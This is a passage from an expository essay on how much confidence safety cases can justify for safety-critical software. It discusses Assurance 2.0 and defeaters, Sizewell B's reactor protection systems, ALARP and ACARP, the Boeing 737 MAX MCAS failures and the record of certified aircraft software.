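Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025. They accept many of the counterexamples as fair criticism of other methods, but argue that their own avoids them because assessors check the logic first. Nobody could judge a claim true from a failed proof, so the assessors would correct the argument before calculating anything. For the distrusted hazard list, their method would also multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence that the list is complete. If the first is 90%, the result is 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. This is clearly better than the network's behaviour.

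Checking the logic first deals with extreme cases but not moderate ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that one weak subclaim among many has little effect on their calculations. Suppose assessors accept 20 subclaims as true, 19 with 95% confidence and one with 60%. The equally weighted average is about 93%, but confidence that all 20 are true cannot exceed 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the assessors to notice the weak subclaim when they look at the individual figures. The assessors probably would, but a regulator who received only the 93% average would not know the weak subclaim was there.

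Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about dividing up hazards is weaker. They take two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%, and replace the first with ten smaller ones at 95%, which raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived because each part of a divided test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. That is true of test campaigns, but an assessor who is 95% sure that developers have dealt with a broad hazard must be at least 95% sure about each part of it, so splitting the hazard raises the average to at least 90.9%. A better defence is to weight hazards by their share of the risk, as they already recommend. If the broad hazard accounts for half the risk, so do its ten parts together, and with 95% confidence in each part the average stays at 72.5%.

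Bloomfield and Rushby argued in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measure can capture confidence. Bloomfield's slides for NCC Group (2024) describe the numbers as a way to explore assessments and trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". Bloomfield and Rushby largely agree with Graydon and Holloway that a regulator should not grant a licence just because a calculation reached some percentage.

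### Tests since 2016

Graydon and Holloway suggested three kinds of research that could show whether a method works. The first is to see whether different people who apply it to the same argument get similar results. Such agreement is necessary but not enough, since a method that always gave medium confidence would pass. The second is to see whether the method gives similar figures for different acceptable arguments about the same system. The third and most demanding is to compare the figures with accident records, which is difficult because accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential.

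It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled test of accuracy since then. Bloomfield and Rushby mention several later experiments, surveys and interviews, but say these explored users' opinions and experiences. Few participants were enthusiastic about numbers, and some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". The newer studies described in the previous section did not provide such a test either. The case for the newer methods still rests mainly on reasoning and worked examples.

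### Trust that the figure has not earned

A figure such as 86.4% looks more exact than "fairly confident", even when both come from the same guesses. Graydon and Holloway call this overprecision. They think a calculated figure could be riskier than a verbal judgement of equal quality, because readers may give it more weight. They describe what decision-makers might end up trusting as "superficially plausible nonsense", a phrase from Bev Littlewood, who has spent much of his career applying probability to software.

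This fear is reasonable, but Graydon and Holloway cite no experiment that tests whether readers behave this way. Their stronger point is that hardly any of the papers said how much confidence was enough, so a reader told that confidence is 80% could not know whether to approve the system, reject it or ask for more work. The worst-case bound avoids this problem by converting the doubt into a risk that people can compare with a limit. However, it requires the figure to be the probability that the claim is true, which a sufficiency score of 0.777 or a rating of 1.85 is not.

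### Arguments written to persuade

The figures also depend on people who may want a particular answer. Nancy Leveson, who worked with John Knight on the experiment with separately written programs, has criticized safety cases for this. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites her objection that they tend to suffer from confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. Developers have to argue that the system is safe, so they look for evidence that it is. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, Andrew Rae adds that, in Leveson's view, regulators who read such an argument may adopt the developers' mindset when they should challenge it.

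The usual example of how safety cases can go wrong is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review of 2009 named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and said that they had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The MIT piece draws the lesson that people can spend their time writing elaborate arguments for a system's safety and do little to make it safe. This criticism applies to safety cases in general, with or without confidence figures. But calculating confidence adds to the paperwork, and if the writers were too optimistic in judging the evidence, the calculation will carry that optimism through to the top claim.

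Some proposers hoped their methods would reduce the bias. Ayoub and colleagues ask the analyst both how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is, which should make the analyst think about reasons for doubt. The question is sensible, but Graydon and Holloway found no test of whether it works. In their example with the operating records, the averaging hid the contrary evidence that the question had brought out.

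Peter Ladkin questioned Leveson's criticism on the same mailing list, asking why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation do not suffer from the bias too. In a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one participant observed that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, with no sign of a systematic difference in how assessors approach them. This is one person's experience, and it would not reveal a bias that affected both groups. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

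### Nothing to count

A further objection is that the chance of a flaw in one particular argument has no obvious reference class, meaning a set of similar cases in which someone could count how often flaws occur. Anyone with the records could check a statement that 10% of new airliner types miss their claimed accident rate. A 10% chance that one railway signalling argument is flawed is harder to check, because the argument belongs to several classes, including all safety cases, signalling cases and cases by the same company, and each would have its own rate of flaws. To find any rate at all, one may have to use much less similar cases, as Ord and colleagues did with retracted biomedical papers.

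Graydon and Holloway note that some industries have surveys of how often components fail, but there is generally nothing similar for how strongly a fault tree supports a claim or how often a step of reasoning holds. Many of the papers they reviewed leave these figures to expert judgement, and none gives substantial evidence that the experts' figures are good enough. In three of the methods, the analyst scores a piece of evidence without considering which claim it supports. A test report may be strong evidence that a program meets its specification but weak evidence that the specification is right, so a single score for it means little.

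Bloomfield and Rushby reply that confidence is a subjective probability, preferably one that several assessors agree on, and was never meant to be a frequency. A subjective probability does not need a single correct reference class, but it still needs evidence. A regulator has little reason to act on "95% confident" unless about 95% of the claims that assessors hold with that confidence turn out to be true. This can be checked over many different claims even when each argument is unique, so the objection is a reason to test the assessors but does not rule out confidence figures in principle.

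### Whether judgement does better

The counterexamples show that a method can fail, but they don't show that engineers who read the same safety case and form an overall opinion would do better. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might still be more accurate on average than the alternatives, but they say its proposers have to show this by experiment. They also point out that reviewers already have systematic procedures that don't use numbers, so reviewers who reject the calculations would not have to guess.

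The same demand for evidence applies to those procedures. Habli and colleagues observe that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective or worth their cost. In Cyra and Górski's experiment, students who judged the same simple argument twice often gave a different judgement the second time, and a full safety case is far harder to judge. So the NASA report gives a regulator good reason not to replace judgement with a calculation, but little reason to think judgement alone is reliable.

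The most important reply to the sceptics is that refusing to give a figure often amounts to treating the doubt as zero. Suppose a regulator won't say how likely it is that a claim of 10⁻⁹ is wrong, but still uses 10⁻⁹ in the risk calculation for the whole aircraft. If the failure probability could be one in a thousand when the claim is wrong, the worst value used earlier, this is reasonable only if the chance that the claim is wrong is well below one in a million. No sceptic would defend such a figure, and leaving it unstated makes it harder to challenge.

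A rough figure for the doubt is enough to show the problem. If assessors can say only that the doubt is between 1% and 10%, the worst-case bound is uncertain by a factor of ten, but leaving out the doubt would understate the bound by a factor of at least ten thousand. The NASA counterexamples do not affect this calculation, because it needs no network and no rule for combining beliefs. The objection about missing data still applies, because the calculation needs some value for *d*.

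A consistent sceptic can avoid the charge by acting on the doubt without measuring it. A sceptical regulator might require a simple backup, limit the first fleet to a few aircraft, or make the developers answer every objection reviewers can find. These precautions are sensible whatever the value of *d*, but someone still has to decide when they are enough.

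## The case for reducing doubt instead of measuring it

Developers who distrust confidence figures can still reduce their doubt. They can keep looking for objections to the safety argument and answering them until no important ones remain. They can also work on the system and how people use it, for example by adding a simple backup or closely monitoring the first few copies in service. Safety-critical industries do both, and neither approach seems to require a value for *d*.

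### Closing the gaps in an argument

Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby first set out in 2020, is a demanding way of working on the argument. Its central rule requires every step to be deductive, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true.

Many everyday arguments fail this test. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives an example from Holloway, one of the two NASA reviewers. A teenager wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and the teenager's father asks for a case that Tim is a safe driver. The case has four subclaims: Tim meets the legal requirements, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is making him drive less safely than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these are the most important topics and whether they are enough. The case leaves gaps, because all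 four subclaims could be true of someone who has never driven at night.

Under Assurance 2.0, the case would also need a justified side-claim that anyone who meets these four conditions is a safe driver. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on this because, if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing, and the gap could hide a safety flaw. Writing down the side-claim gives the father a definite statement about drivers to accept or reject, though it does not remove the doubt.

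Developers must also separate what their evidence measured from what they want to conclude from it. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American military aircraft in the Second World War. Bullet holes were counted only on planes that returned from combat, which had 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. These counts showed where a plane could take damage and still return, not which part most needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised adding armour where there were no holes.

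Assessors judge how much a piece of evidence supports a claim by comparing their confidence before and after seeing it. One measure is the logarithm of the later confidence divided by the earlier. An expert who goes from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9) gives log₁₀(0.9/0.5), or 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider lukewarm. Another measure compares the likelihood of the evidence if the claim were true with its likelihood if the claim were false, which makes the assessor consider the opposite view. On either measure, evidence counts for more when it would otherwise be surprising. After one successful test campaign, a second success is unsurprising, so a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, usually adds more.

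### Defeaters and the stopping rule

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in the argument. Anyone can attach a doubt to part of an Assurance 2.0 case. Someone must then investigate the doubt and either dismiss it or refine it into a defeater, such as "the justification for this step is inadequate", with its own evidence and reasoning. If the defeater is correct, the developers have to change the argument, and perhaps the system. If it is mistaken, they show why, sometimes by raising another defeater against it. They can keep the exchange on file so that later reviewers with the same doubt can find the answer.

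A disputed claim counts as unsupported until the dispute is settled, and so does every claim that depends on it. A single correct defeater therefore removes support from the top claim, however good the rest of the evidence is. The disputed claim does not count as false, because a claim can be true even when the reasons given for it are bad.

Developers can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it. Francis Bacon proposed this kind of reasoning for science in 1620. Bloomfield and Rushby cite its successful use on the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider's equipment.

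The developers can stop when the argument is indefeasible, meaning that no credible objection is left that could change the decision. The assessors then write a "sentencing statement" explaining how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they have decided.

Requiring developers to raise objections to their own work partly answers Leveson's criticism that safety cases suffer from confirmation bias, and the record shows how hard they tried. But developers who are too optimistic to notice a hazard will probably miss the objection about it too, so outside reviewers are still needed.

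### Doubts that stay in the record

Some doubts cannot be resolved. Engineers might design a system to tolerate two simultaneous faults and have good evidence that this is enough for any expected mission, but three faults could still occur together. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, developers can leave such a doubt in the case if they estimate its risk (likelihood multiplied by consequences) and record their decision to accept it.

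Bloomfield and Rushby treat a doubt as significant if its risk is above an agreed threshold, and significant doubts have to be removed or reduced. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many minor doubts together could exceed it. For example, a static analysis tool may be unable to decide some questions about a program, so people have to check them by hand. They suggest that ten such questions might be acceptable but a hundred would not. If reviewers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each question wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 1% for ten questions and about 10% for a hundred. Minor doubts are manageable if their total risk stays below the threshold. Others, such as warnings about programming style, are negligible even in large numbers. Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the final assessment.

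This part of the method is sensible, but it involves measuring doubt. Judging whether a doubt's likelihood and consequences together fall below a threshold requires at least a rough estimate of each.

### Where probability comes in

Bloomfield and Rushby mainly judge a safety argument by whether it is sound, which is a yes-or-no question. The calculations through the argument described earlier are secondary and address questions of degree. If a requirement is numerical, such as a probability of failure on demand below one in a million, they recommend putting the number in the claim and supporting it with evidence in the usual way.

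Bloomfield and Rushby use probability differently, to combine the finished argument with statistical testing through conservative Bayesian inference. If assessors are 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, and it runs for *n* hours without a failure, the worst-case chance that it will run another 10*n* hours without one rises to only about 96%. Nearly all of the assurance therefore comes from the assessors' confidence in the argument.

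The 95% therefore matters a great deal, and it is unclear how to choose it. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby stressed that the absolute values from their confidence calculations meant little. Assessors who accept that no remaining objection could change the decision still have to judge whether that makes them 95% or 99.9% confident.

### Whether an unknown defeater remains

Nobody can know that every defeater has been found. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that people are fallible and cannot be certain that an argument's premises are true. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) likewise treats a safety claim as fallible knowledge, even when a safety case justifies it.

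The stopping rule needs the word "credible", because without it a review would never end. But people can judge whether an objection is credible only by what they already know. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test might well have called their argument indefeasible, because they did not expect lithium-7 to add to the explosion.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an argument has a serious flaw, and that a review searching for objections would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If the review finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. A second review that is equally good and independent, and also finds nothing, lowers it to about 0.4%. In the earlier example with a claimed bound of 10⁻⁹ and a worst value of 10⁻³, the doubt had to fall below about one in a million, which would take eight such independent reviews that all found nothing.

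Real reviews are not independent, because reviewers share training, assumptions and documents. If one in a hundred serious flaws is of a kind no reviewer would notice, further reviews cannot bring the chance of a flaw much below 0.1%. These figures are invented, but they show that a thorough search can greatly reduce doubt and still leave far too much to ignore when the claimed bound is very small.

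The search for objections also works better for some systems than for others, because failing to find any is weak evidence when nobody knows what to look for. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. They warn that it may be impossible to find good reasons to trust machine-learning systems after they have been built, because they lack a design that could supply those reasons. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to AI and finds that it is easier to list the ways an AI coding agent could cause harm than the ways a future superintelligence could.

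One clear advantage of looking for defeaters over calculating confidence is that a correct defeater identifies something developers can fix, whereas a doubt of 5% does not help them find the flaw. Treating an indefeasible argument as certain would still be a mistake.

### Sizewell B

If a flaw may remain after every review, engineers can design a plant so that the flaw does less harm. This is how the parties got around their disagreement over the software at Sizewell B.

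The Sizewell B nuclear plant has two systems for shutting down the reactor in an emergency. A minister told the UK Parliament that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). Another minister said that the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the primary system's software to operate without an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

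The primary system had four redundant channels, all running the same software. If a circuit broke in one channel, the others could still work, but a software fault would be present in all four. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported the original requirement of 0.0001, and the parties settled on 0.001. That evidence included the quality of the development process, tests and static analysis of the finished program, according to Bishop and colleagues.

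The weaker claim was enough partly because the safety argument could rely more on the secondary system. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, an official study group's report (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), gives the secondary system's figure as 0.0001.

An example with invented fault rates shows how a plant can manage with the weaker claim. Suppose a common fault occurs once a year and both systems protect against it. If the primary system fails with probability 0.001 and the secondary with probability 0.0001, and they fail independently, both will fail about once in ten million years, because 0.001 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁷. Now suppose a rare fault occurs once in 10,000 years and only the primary system protects against it. The rate of unprotected faults is again 10⁻⁷ per year, because 0.0001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷. The weaker figure is enough in the second case only because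 the fault is so rare, so the safety case also depends on knowing how often each fault occurs.

The regulators accepted the system at the revised figure, relying on the quality of the development process and extensive static analysis. There was also an independent assessment of the design. Littlewood and colleagues say the buyer put about as much effort into this assessment as the developer had put in, while defence projects aimed to limit such assessments to perhaps a few per cent of the development budget.

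Bishop and colleagues cite May, Hughes and Lunn's *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* (1995) for the statistical testing that followed licensing. Littlewood and Wright's *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997) describes a test of an unnamed reactor protection system that closely matches Sizewell B's. The operator volunteered to run the test separately from licensing. A simulator would present 5,000 realistic demands, and the system had to handle all of them correctly. This is slightly more than the number needed for 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 0.001.

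Littlewood and Wright also considered what should happen after a failure. The operator would have to fix the fault, but repeating the same test would be too lenient, because even a poor system would eventually pass if it were retested enough times. If the first failure came on demand 1,000, they would require 5,635 further demands without a failure. If it came on demand 4,602, they would require only 2,033, because the many demands handled safely before the failure also count as evidence.

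They also warned against treating 99% confidence in an upper bound of 0.001 as near certainty, which they called "a dangerously misleading view". The remaining 1% of the probability could lie anywhere between 0.001 and 1.

Sizewell B is good evidence that a simple second system can settle a dispute about software without anyone agreeing on a confidence figure. It is weaker evidence that regulators can do without such figures altogether, because they still had to decide that the evidence was good enough to support a failure probability of 0.001, and nobody recorded how confident they were. The statistical test that could have informed that decision came later.

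### Limits on claims for software

At Sizewell B, the original requirement for the primary system was at the limit of what the inspectorate thought anyone could demonstrate. Littlewood and colleagues explain that the British nuclear industry would not accept a claim better than a 10⁻⁵ probability of failure on demand for any set of identical redundant systems. In 1991 the inspectorate judged that a safety system's software could do no better than about 10⁻⁴, and only if it fully met the strict requirements of the special case procedure. It did not think available techniques could demonstrate 10⁻⁵. Failing to meet any part of the procedure would weaken the claim further.

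The time needed for testing gives some support to this limit. Each test of the Sizewell B system took about five minutes, so running the 4,600 demands needed for 99% confidence in 10⁻³ one at a time would take 16 days. Reaching 10⁻⁴ would take about 160 days, and 10⁻⁵ more than four years. Littlewood and colleagues thought that testing might justify 10⁻⁴ at considerable expense, but not a much lower figure.

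A claim limit also encourages engineers to add a different kind of backup. Littlewood and colleagues suggested assuming that a second, separately designed software system improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. Engineers can claim a larger improvement from a very simple hard-wired backup, because they can be more confident that it is free of some kinds of design fault.

These limits are implicit, rough estimates of doubt. An inspector who refuses to accept 10⁻⁵, however good the paperwork, has decided that the chance of a mistake is too large for that number to be meaningful. Such a limit is easy to apply and hard for developers to manipulate. But it is the same for all software that meets the procedure, so a developer who reduces the doubt further gets no credit. A claim at the limit may also be too optimistic. If there is a 1% chance that the claim is wrong, and the pfd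 could then be 0.01, that possibility alone contributes 10⁻⁴ to the bound.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now does the inspectorate's job. An earlier edition of its guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) had an appendix on software reliability claims and another on using diverse computer-based systems. Issue 7 identifies one key principle specifically for computer-based safety systems. Two general principles support it, one on the form of reliability claims and the other on measures to achieve reliability.

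A more recent design assessment by ONR describes a situation much like Sizewell B's. The company proposing the reactor had found significant shortfalls in how its FirmSys software platform was developed, and ONR considered its plan to address them suitable. ONR also concluded that a hardware-based secondary protection system made the layers of defence different enough from one another.

### As confident as reasonably practicable

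British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". Some risks are too high to accept except in extraordinary circumstances. Below that level, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is out of proportion to the benefit.

In the study group's discussions in the 1990s, someone suggested a companion rule called ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable". An operator would have to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable and also gather as much evidence as reasonably practicable that it had done so. A developer could not stop at the first evidence that seemed to support the required probability of failure on demand if it could easily gather more.

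The suggestion fills a gap. Littlewood and colleagues point out that ALARP applies to making a system dependable, but that assessors use their own judgement to decide how much evidence is needed to demonstrate this. Their final report recommended that official guidance recognize the importance of confidence and define what makes a safety case "adequate".

ACARP would still be hard to apply. Even ALARP requires comparing the cost of an improvement with the reduction in risk, which Littlewood and colleagues admit is difficult when the risk comes from design faults. ACARP would require comparing the cost with the gain in confidence instead. A cheap and obviously useful check needs no figures to justify it, but deciding whether another year of testing is worthwhile requires some idea of how much doubt it would remove.

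By 2011, according to Bishop and colleagues, nobody had adopted the proposal for a formal demonstration of confidence. However, the British nuclear regulator's 2006 principles required "confidence-building" by people independent of the supplier, who had to check the finished software thoroughly, preferably by different methods, and assess the whole test programme. The operator had to compensate for any weaknesses in the development process with measures aimed specifically at them. The Ministry of Defence's 2007 standard gave guidance on high, medium and low confidence, but only in words. Regulators therefore required much of the extra work that ACARP would have demanded, but did not say how much confidence that work had to produce.

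### Margins, monitoring and small first fleets

NASA allows for doubt by leaving a margin between the risk its analysts calculate and the risk it will tolerate. The margin covers "unknown and underappreciated" risks. Suppose NASA would tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of losing a spacecraft and assumed that the risks its analysts had missed or underestimated were as large as the ones they had calculated. Designers would then have to bring the calculated risk down to 1 in 200. Such a margin is an estimate of how incomplete these analyses tend to be, so it still measures doubt, but for a class of projects rather than one particular argument. A project's own engineers don't have to estimate how likely they are to be wrong.

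Other precautions take effect after a system enters service. Operators watch for near misses as well as accidents and use what they learn to correct the original analysis. They also start with a small fleet, so the regulator at first needs confidence in only a few months of operation. Rushby adds in *Indefeasible Assurance* that the authorities can ground the fleet and fix the problem, as they did with the Boeing 787. He calls this account a "rational reconstruction" of how certification works, meaning it explains why the practice makes sense, whether or not regulators reason that way.

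Monitoring and small fleets are useful against a flaw that causes several near misses before it causes an accident, but much less useful if the first sign of trouble is a crash. They also require the operator to act on the warning, which may be expensive, and the pressure to keep operating grows with the fleet. Before the first flight, a regulator can deal with some of this by setting the conditions under which operation must stop.

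Strigini (2023) wanted newer industries to copy the good practice of mature ones such as aviation, including strict monitoring, but not the theory that a verified claim can be treated as true. This seems right, because much of a new aircraft type's safety may come from precautions that its safety case does not mention. A company that copied only the paperwork would miss them.

### What a stated doubt would add

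These precautions already presuppose that safety claims can be wrong, which is why Bishop and colleagues want the stated risk to include the doubt. They say their 2025 argument for this gives current practice in authorizing early operation "a more solid basis".

An example with figures like Sizewell B's shows how stating the doubt could change the calculated risk. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the primary system's pfd is below 0.001 and 99% confident that the secondary system's is below 0.0001. If either claim is false, that system's pfd could be as high as 1. The worst-case bounds are then about 0.051 and 0.010. If the two systems fail independently and the doubts about them are also independent, the bound for both failing on the same demand is about 0.0005. Multiplying the two claimed figures gives 10⁻⁷, about 5,000 times lower.

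The calculation also shows which further work would help most:

- Strengthening the primary system's claim to 0.0001, with the same 95% confidence, would lower the combined bound by less than 2%.
- Halving the doubt about the secondary system would nearly halve the combined bound.
- A one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that made both systems fail would almost triple the combined bound, so looking for shared mistakes could be more valuable than either of the other two.

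The 95% and 99% are invented, but the advice does not depend much on their exact values. If the doubt about the primary system were 1% or 10%, strengthening its claim would still lower the bound by less than a tenth, and halving the doubt about the secondary system would still nearly halve the bound. Rough figures are enough to compare these options, but not to decide whether a combined bound of 0.0005 is acceptable.

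That decision needs better evidence about the size of the doubt. In their slides, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) recommend studying history to learn roughly how often verified safety claims have been wrong, for each kind of system and claim.

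## How often accepted safety claims have been wrong

How often regulators have accepted false safety claims is evidence about the doubt, *d*, while the danger posed by the systems approved on those claims is evidence about the worst value if wrong, *w*. In their 2024 position paper, Bishop and colleagues write that accepted claims prove wrong every now and then, but "seem usually not to be very dangerously wrong".

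If safety claims are rarely wrong, and the true risk is only slightly higher than claimed when they are, allowing for doubt changes the risk figure little. But by the earlier formula, a chance above one in a thousand that a claim is false would add more risk than the claimed one accident in a billion flights, even if the true risk were then only one in a million.

Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly a claim can fail, but they do not say how many safety claims have been false.

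### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The first was a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and the second an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. On both flights a sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

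According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would operate when it should not. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing rated this hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A major failure may increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control, and the rules allow it to happen far more often than a catastrophic one.

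Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would easily recognize the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and follow a memorized procedure if the movement continued. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, and Boeing used them for the flight controls of all its models.

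Boeing tested pilots' responses in a flight simulator by moving the simulated tail surface as MCAS would. The pilots saw a control wheel turning, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause this. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's column shake, which warns of a possible stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, rather than the single problem tested in the simulator. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it repeated the pilot evaluation in a simulator and kept the same rating.

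The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses with what happened on the two accident flights and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same fault. That earlier crew noticed that the aircraft was adjusting itself, and the captain switched off the electric motor that moved the tail surface. He switched it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and completed the flight by hand. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few movements. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor, but the aircraft was already pulling nose-down. The flight data suggest that the switches were later back in their normal position, and MCAS acted once more. The NTSB concluded that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

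The Ethiopian crash also showed that a second safety judgement was wrong. On 7 November 2018 the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual, which told pilots how to recognize the fault and to leave the motor switched off. It then assessed the remaining risk, on 3 December according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reports that the assessment predicted more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the design. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and the Ethiopian crash came three months later.

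These findings are limited because the NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and, according to a statement published with its recommendations, did not analyse the pilots' actions in the two crashes. The FAA's reasoning is harder to examine. A National Academies of Sciences panel later reviewed the FAA's method of assessing risk and recommended substantial improvements, but according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 assessment with the panel.

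### How wrong the claim was

Let *s* be the chance that a false sensor reading sets off MCAS on a given flight, and *c* the chance that the crew then fails to recover. The chance of a crash from this cause is *s* × *c*. By rating the hazard as major, Boeing in effect assumed that *c* was close to zero. If *s* were one in 100,000, for example, *c* would have to be below one in 10,000 to keep the rate of such crashes below one in a billion flights.

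Two of the three known flights with the fault ended in a crash. Three flights are a very small sample, two of them involved the same aircraft, and other crews may have dealt with the fault without investigators hearing of it. But even if there had been another hundred such flights, all of them safe, *c* would be about 2%, or 200 times too high in this example, so the assumption about pilots was badly wrong.

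The aircraft's accident rate was still low in absolute terms. Assuming the fleet had made half a million flights by the time of the second crash, the rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight. This is thousands of times the limit for a catastrophic failure, but 250 times lower than the *w* of one in a thousand in Bishop and colleagues' example, so it gives some support to their view that false claims are usually not very dangerous. The doubt is still not negligible, because a 1% doubt with a *w* of 4 × 10⁻⁶ would add 4 × 10⁻⁸ to the risk, which is forty times a claimed figure of one in a billion.

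The rate was this low because the sensors seldom failed. An assessor could have used this fact before either crash. Even if every crew failed to recover, the risk from this cause could not exceed *s*, so a well-supported figure for *s* would have given the assessor a fallback claim. The assessor could also have used it to see how much of the safety case depended on the pilots.

The MAX therefore gives a rough lower limit for *w* in similar cases, since an assessor who has seen one aircraft type go wrong by this much can hardly rule out the same for another. *w* could be higher, because the next mistake may not need a rare sensor failure to trigger it.

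The MAX is much weaker evidence about *d*. It is famous because it crashed, and one failure chosen for that reason gives no frequency without a count of the approvals that turned out well. That count must also allow for shared mistakes. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make the manufacturers of every other large airliner certified in the United States check their assumptions about pilots, and that it alert foreign regulators with similar rules. If the safety cases of 20 aircraft types rest on the same assumption, they are not 20 independent tests of how reliable safety cases are.

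People had long known about this weakness. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry found that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design, but regulators went on accepting hazard ratings that depended on that probability.

The design had also changed. The MAX was derived from an aircraft with a long service record, but earlier 737s did not have MCAS, so their safe flights were no evidence of how crews would cope with it. Estimates of *d* from past approvals have the same problem, because the cases that most need an estimate are those that involve something new.

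### Certified software

Daniels and Tudor think the record of aircraft software shows that the guidance in DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, has been sufficient, and that the situation is better than Littlewood and Strigini feared in 1993. They write that in nearly 30 years of service under this guidance, nobody has blamed the loss of an airliner in passenger service on software that failed to implement its requirements.

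The result is impressive, but it depends on what one counts. Daniels and Tudor themselves describe four accidents in which the software met its requirements and the requirements were unsafe:

- In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway. Its braking devices deployed late because the software had to wait until both main wheels carried weight.
- In São Paulo in 2007, another A320 overran after the pilot moved only one of the two thrust levers to reverse. The requirements did not allow for that combination.
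- In the two MAX crashes, MCAS did what its requirements specified when a sensor failed.

The count is zero under Daniels and Tudor's rule and at least four if unsafe requirements are included. Both counts are legitimate. The first is evidence that developers rarely make dangerous mistakes when turning requirements into code. But passengers and regulators need to know whether the aircraft is safe, which also depends on the requirements, and the record on that is worse.

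A mathematical proof has the same limitation. Even if engineers had flawlessly proved that the MCAS program met its requirements, the aircraft would still have crashed. Daniels and Tudor hope that formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, will also make the requirements unambiguous, complete and consistent. This should help with some errors, but a requirement to push the nose down whenever one sensor gives a high reading is already clear and consistent, and only someone who knows about aircraft would see that it is dangerous.

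Even the narrower count doesn't show that every aircraft type meets the usual target. Suppose all certified software together had flown for a billion hours without causing an accident. We could then be 95% confident that its average accident rate was below about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is close to the target. But one type could be much worse than the average. If that type had flown 1% of those hours and its software caused accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target, there would still be a 37% chance that it had caused none.

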